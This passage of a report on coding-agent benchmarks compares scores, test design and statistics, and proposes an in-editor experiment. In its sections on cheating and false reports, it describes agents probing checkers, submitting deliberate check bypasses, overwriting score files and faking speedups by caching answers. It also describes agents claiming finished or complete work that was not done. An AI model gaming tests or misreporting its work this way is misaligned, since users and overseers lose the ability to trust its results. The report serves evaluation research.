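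Replit has a stake in these results. It uses the benchmark to choose models for its platform, and Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) lists Catasta as Replit's president and head of AI. According to *Partial Routing* (2026), the product descriptions in the first ViBench came from anonymised records of Replit's own users, and Replit uses that benchmark alongside live experiments to vet changes to its agent. Replit therefore has good reason to want a test that predicts what its customers get, since a misleading one would lead it to pick the wrong model. It also benefits if people believe they can get a finished product without programming. Model developers who want Replit's business have a reason to train for such products. Replit keeps nine of the products private to guard against this, but outsiders can check only the other eight.

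### Multi-step SWE

*Multi-step SWE* gave nine recent models much larger requests. Its 69 chains contain 574 steps, each with a budget of two to four hours. The models ran in command-line harnesses and attempted every chain four times. An attempt solves a chain only if it earns full credit at every step.

| Model | Chains solved per attempt | Solved in at least one of four attempts | Steps passed |
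|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Every model failed on the same 38 of the 69 chains. Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is not good evidence that it is the better model, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 11.6% to 25.7%.

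In one chain, the agent writes a C program that executes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, then updates it for 13 successive changes to Ethereum's rules. Across all models, 13 to 16 of the 36 attempts passed each of the first seven steps, but only three to six passed each of the last three. Three attempts solved the whole chain. The last three steps also introduce difficult new cryptography, so accumulated mistakes may not fully explain the decline.

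The same problem affects the benchmark's most striking result, that a step succeeds 70.2% of the time after a passed step but 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Inherited bugs must explain part of this gap, but most passed steps also come from strong models and easy chains. Starting each step from correct code could separate the two effects, but the paper leaves such runs to future work. BOBA-Bench made that comparison and found that correct code reduced failures after a failed request by 9 to 19 percentage points, much less than the 56-point gap here.

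### Why the two results differ

The size of the requests is probably the main reason for the difference between the scores. If every request had the same chance of success, finishing 65% of ViBench products after 14 requests would require a success rate of about 97% per request, while solving 18.5% of eight-step Multi-step SWE chains would require about 81% per step. A ViBench request adds a feature to a web application, a kind of program that is very common in models' training data. The first step of one Multi-step SWE chain is to write an interpreter for the programming language PHP, and the reference solution has about 37,000 lines of C.

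The benchmarks also score at different times. ViBench 2.0 grades only the finished product, so an agent can break something at the third request and repair it at the ninth without penalty. Multi-step SWE checks each step as it happens and gives no credit for the chain if any step fails. But this difference cannot account for most of the gap, because Opus 5.5's scores under the two rules were only 11 points apart in BOBA-Bench.

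The number of hidden tests per task also matters. ViBench 2.0 has a little over two plans per request, though one plan may check several things. Each step of the Ethereum chain has between 1,044 and 3,848 test cases for its new rules. A fault that appears only with unusual input would often go unnoticed in ViBench 2.0 but cause the Ethereum chain to fail.

Multi-step SWE counts some working programs as failures. In eighteen of its chains, the agent must make a library faster, and a step passes only if the agent's version is faster than the reference solution. In 88.2% of the failed speed steps, the output was correct but the code was too slow. This requirement makes the scoring stricter, but it doesn't explain why the best result is low. Opus 5.5 solved 34.7% of the speed chains, and its overall score would fall to about 13% without them. It did worst on chains where the agent must update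 a program to follow successive versions of a standard, solving 8.8% of them.

ViBench 2.0 is more relevant to a person who wants a booking website, and Multi-step SWE to a team that maintains a database engine. An average of the two scores would not represent either kind of work.

### Cheating on tests

A high score is not evidence of ability if the agent got it by tampering with the tests. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, searched 1,300 runs for attempts at tampering, using a language model to read each log and rate how suspicious the agent's actions were. Each of their 20 tasks is a single large project, such as writing a C compiler in Rust, rather than a chain, and would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours.

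In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as probing the checker or opening a solution file. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, the final submission contained a deliberate way around the checks. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, so none earned credit.

GPT-5.5 submitted such a bypass in 26.0% of its 200 runs, and no agent in the experiment solved more than 30% of the tasks honestly. Without the defences, bypasses would have made up close to half of GPT-5.5's apparent successes, or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bypass rate was 22.0% and Opus 4.7's was 0.5%, so weak checks would also have changed the ranking. These models all have successors, which may behave differently.

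Desai and colleagues found no successful cheats, but they would have counted a run as an honest success if the agent had fooled the tests and left no trace in its log. They therefore call their rates lower bounds.

*Multi-step SWE* reports attacks that its own team made on the tests before release. In one, an encryption library stored its answers to repeated inputs, which made a function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The benchmark now changes the input at every timed call. In another, a background process overwrote the file containing the score. The risk is greater in a chain of requests, because a process started at the third request could still be running at the tenth if the sandbox stays on. Multi-step SWE avoids this by grading a copy of the workspace in a separate container.

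Agents can also fit their work to visible tests without tampering with anything. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents visible tests of individual features and kept back hidden tests that combined those features. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but failures remained in the hidden ones, and the gap between the two pass rates was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursues the measure instead of the goal. The gap is good evidence that a pass rate on visible tests overstates how well the program works, but it is hard to infer intent from it, because an agent that honestly overlooks how two features interact would produce the same gap.

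In its current index, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* scores an attempt zero if it would have passed but broke the rules, and reports the share of such attempts separately. That share is useful because a user would treat an agent that often cheats differently from one that often fails.

### False reports of finished work

In an editor, the user usually learns from the agent's final message that a request is done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such messages with logs of what the agents had done. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five jobs that require reviewing a set of files, for example a security audit of a billing service. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of them. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools.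 All the files fitted in each model's context window, and the agents were told to report how they had scoped the review.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

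The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, so an honest report isn't a sign of careful work. It is useful because the user then knows that some checking remains.

These percentages do not carry over to feature requests, because the agents only reviewed files. The researchers also made the jobs large and scattered, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

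*Multi-step SWE* used a language model to classify 2,157 final reports from agents building software, without telling it whether the step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it mentioned a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

How useful a report of completion is depends on the model. Opus 5.5 passed 57% of all its steps and 74% of those it reported as complete without reservation, so its reports have some value. For Grok 4.7, the figures are 14% and 18%.

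An agent may also be mistaken about its own work. In one step, Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed all the public tests. Only two of those tests covered floating elements, which text flows around. The hidden tests included 22 that did, and they exposed a mistake in how the program sized these elements. Nothing in the log contradicted the agent's report that the work was complete. Comparing reports with logs can reveal that an agent never opened a file it claimed to have read, but finding this kind of error requires an outside check, such as hidden tests.

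Agents sometimes write correct code but deliver it to the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to a new branch (a separate line of development) instead of the one used by the pull request that the user wanted updated. Hidden tests run on the agent's workspace would have passed, so an evaluation should also check that the work arrived where the user asked for it.

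### Faulty tests

Strict scoring magnifies any error in the tests. Suppose the browser agent in ViBench 2.0 wrongly failed 1% of plans on products that worked perfectly. An agent that built only flawless products, each with 32 plans, would score 0.99^32, or 72%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would score 97%. The best agents score 65%, so grader errors could in principle account for much of the gap between their score and 100%. Catasta validated the grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which also grades web applications with a browser agent, found that different graders can disagree substantially.

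Test makers can catch some faults by running each test on programs whose quality they already know. In ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but not read, every test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. This removes tests that no program or every program would pass, but it keeps tests that require details the agent could not have learned. It also keeps duplicate tests of the same behaviour, which give one feature too much weight. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a remake with 50 tasks, adds controls for duplicates, unfair tests, faulty environments and cheating.

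Even perfect tests cover only what a program can check. METR (2025) suggested that agents may be much better at automatically scored tasks than at the rest of a developer's work. If so, benchmarks overestimate how useful agents are, because people also ask for a clear layout, a sensible error message or code that a colleague can follow.

### Harnesses unlike the product

SWE-Marathon shows how differently one model can behave in two harnesses (the software around the model). GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens (fragments of text) per run in the simple harness Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Cheating accounted for 57% of the GPT-5.5 failures that Desai and colleagues classified in Terminus 2 and 24% of those in Codex. Agents in Terminus 2 repeated an earlier tool call exactly in 32% of cases, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Findings that GPT-5.5 cheats or wastes effort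 therefore partly reflect the harness.

The Multi-step SWE ranking has the same limitation. Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, its developer's own product, while Gemini 4 Argon ran in mini-swe-agent, a minimal research harness. This difference could account for some of the eight points between them. A programmer who uses Gemini in an editor would also be using a third combination of model and harness, which the benchmark did not test.

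None of these experiments included a user either. Someone working in Cursor can watch the edits as they appear, stop the agent when it opens the wrong file and answer its questions. This probably prevents some failures but may introduce others, for example when a hurried user approves a change without reading it.

### A proposed test in a real editor

Each benchmark described so far covers part of what a user needs to know. The proposed test below would combine them in a single experiment inside a commercial editor.

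Researchers first install a fixed version of the editor and turn off automatic updates. They record the versions of the editor, agent and model, the effort setting, all rules files and the date, because a company can change a model without changing its name.

Each chain has 20 requests in five sessions of four. Four messages is a plausible session length, since a third of the JetBrains sessions had at least three. A script types the requests into the editor's chat window, worded as a user would write them. If the agent asks a question, the script gives the same prewritten answer to every agent. After the fourth request, the script closes the session, and the next one opens with the files but without the conversation. To keep this fair, the script tells the agent at the start that later sessions will see only the files. For `spend`, the fourth session could test whether `clear` still asks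 for confirmation.

After every request, the researchers copy the workspace to a separate container and run hidden tests for all the requirements that apply at that point. Each test must first pass on two correct programs with different designs and fail on a deliberately broken one. The chain continues after a failure, so one run gives the strict, isolated and fail-stop scores and shows which bugs the agent later repairs. The researchers also keep the agent's final message for every request and count how often the agent reports success on work that failed. They search the logs for cheating and publish the rate. Some chains should include the helper requests from the proposed reuse test.

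The experiment has three arms:

| Arm | Starting code for each request | External check | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Reference solution to all earlier requests | None | How hard each request is in itself |
| Own code | Whatever the agent left | None | Reliability without help |
| Own code with one check | Whatever the agent left | One message after a failed request, then one chance to repair | The value of a user who notices a fault |

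Suppose an agent passes 98% of requests in the first arm. At that rate, it would complete 20 requests in a row about 67% of the time (0.98^20). If it also completes about 67% of 20-request runs when working on its own code, its earlier work does no measurable harm. If it completes only 45%, its earlier work is making later requests harder, and the saved workspaces should show whether the cause is a hidden bug or poor structure.

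Every request in the first arm needs a new session, because the code comes from somebody else and a conversation in which the agent wrote different code would confuse it. To compare starting code fairly, the researchers should use the first request of each session in the second arm, where the agent also has no earlier conversation.

Evaluators should fix the wording of the external check in advance, because how much detail it gives strongly affects the result. A realistic message for `spend` would be "the October total is too low", which gives the symptom but not the failing test or the cause.

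Each chain should run several times in each arm, because a single run cannot show the kind of inconsistency that IDE-Bench found. The main figure should be the average success of a single attempt.

### How many chains a claim needs

Suppose a company wants to claim that its agent completes at least 99% of chains. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99^n. To support the claim with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that an agent at or below 99% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

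0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The company therefore needs 299 independent chains without a single failure. With one failure it needs 473 chains, and with two it needs 628. The required number depends heavily on the claim:

| Claimed chain success | Chains needed without a failure | Success per request over 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 99.5% |
| 95% | 59 | 99.7% |
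| 99% | 299 | 99.95% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 99.995% |

The last column applies when every request carries the same risk. To succeed on 99% of chains, the agent could fail only about one request in 2,000.

An agent that barely meets the standard, with a true success rate of 99%, would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires 299 straight successes. Even at 99.9%, its chance would be 74%. The company would need either a much better agent or a larger sample that allows for a few failures.

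Current benchmarks are too small to support such a claim, even if an agent got everything right. Succeeding on one run of each of ViBench 2.0's 17 products would support a success rate of at least 84%, and completing all 69 chains of Multi-step SWE would support a rate of at least 96%.

Running the same chains repeatedly does not solve this problem, because the outcome depends heavily on the chain, as it did in BOBA-Bench. If the correlation between runs of one chain were 0.5, ten runs of each of 30 chains would give about as much information as 55 independent chains but cost as much as 300. Outcomes for chains from the same project may also be correlated, so the 299 chains should come from different projects where possible.

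Comparing arms also requires a large sample. If each arm used a separate set of chains, an experiment would need about 600 chains per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like the one from outside messages in BOBA-Bench (from 51% to 59%). Using the same chains in every arm should reduce this number, because it removes differences in difficulty between arms.

The experiment would be expensive, but a company could afford it. On CursorBench, Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting cost $11.88 per task. At that price, one arm of 299 chains of 20 requests each would cost about $71,000, not including the cost of writing the requests and tests. The result would apply only to the recorded version of the product and to projects like those in the sample.

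Showing that an agent is unreliable takes far fewer chains than showing that it is reliable. An agent that completes 65% of chains would, on average, first fail by the third chain.
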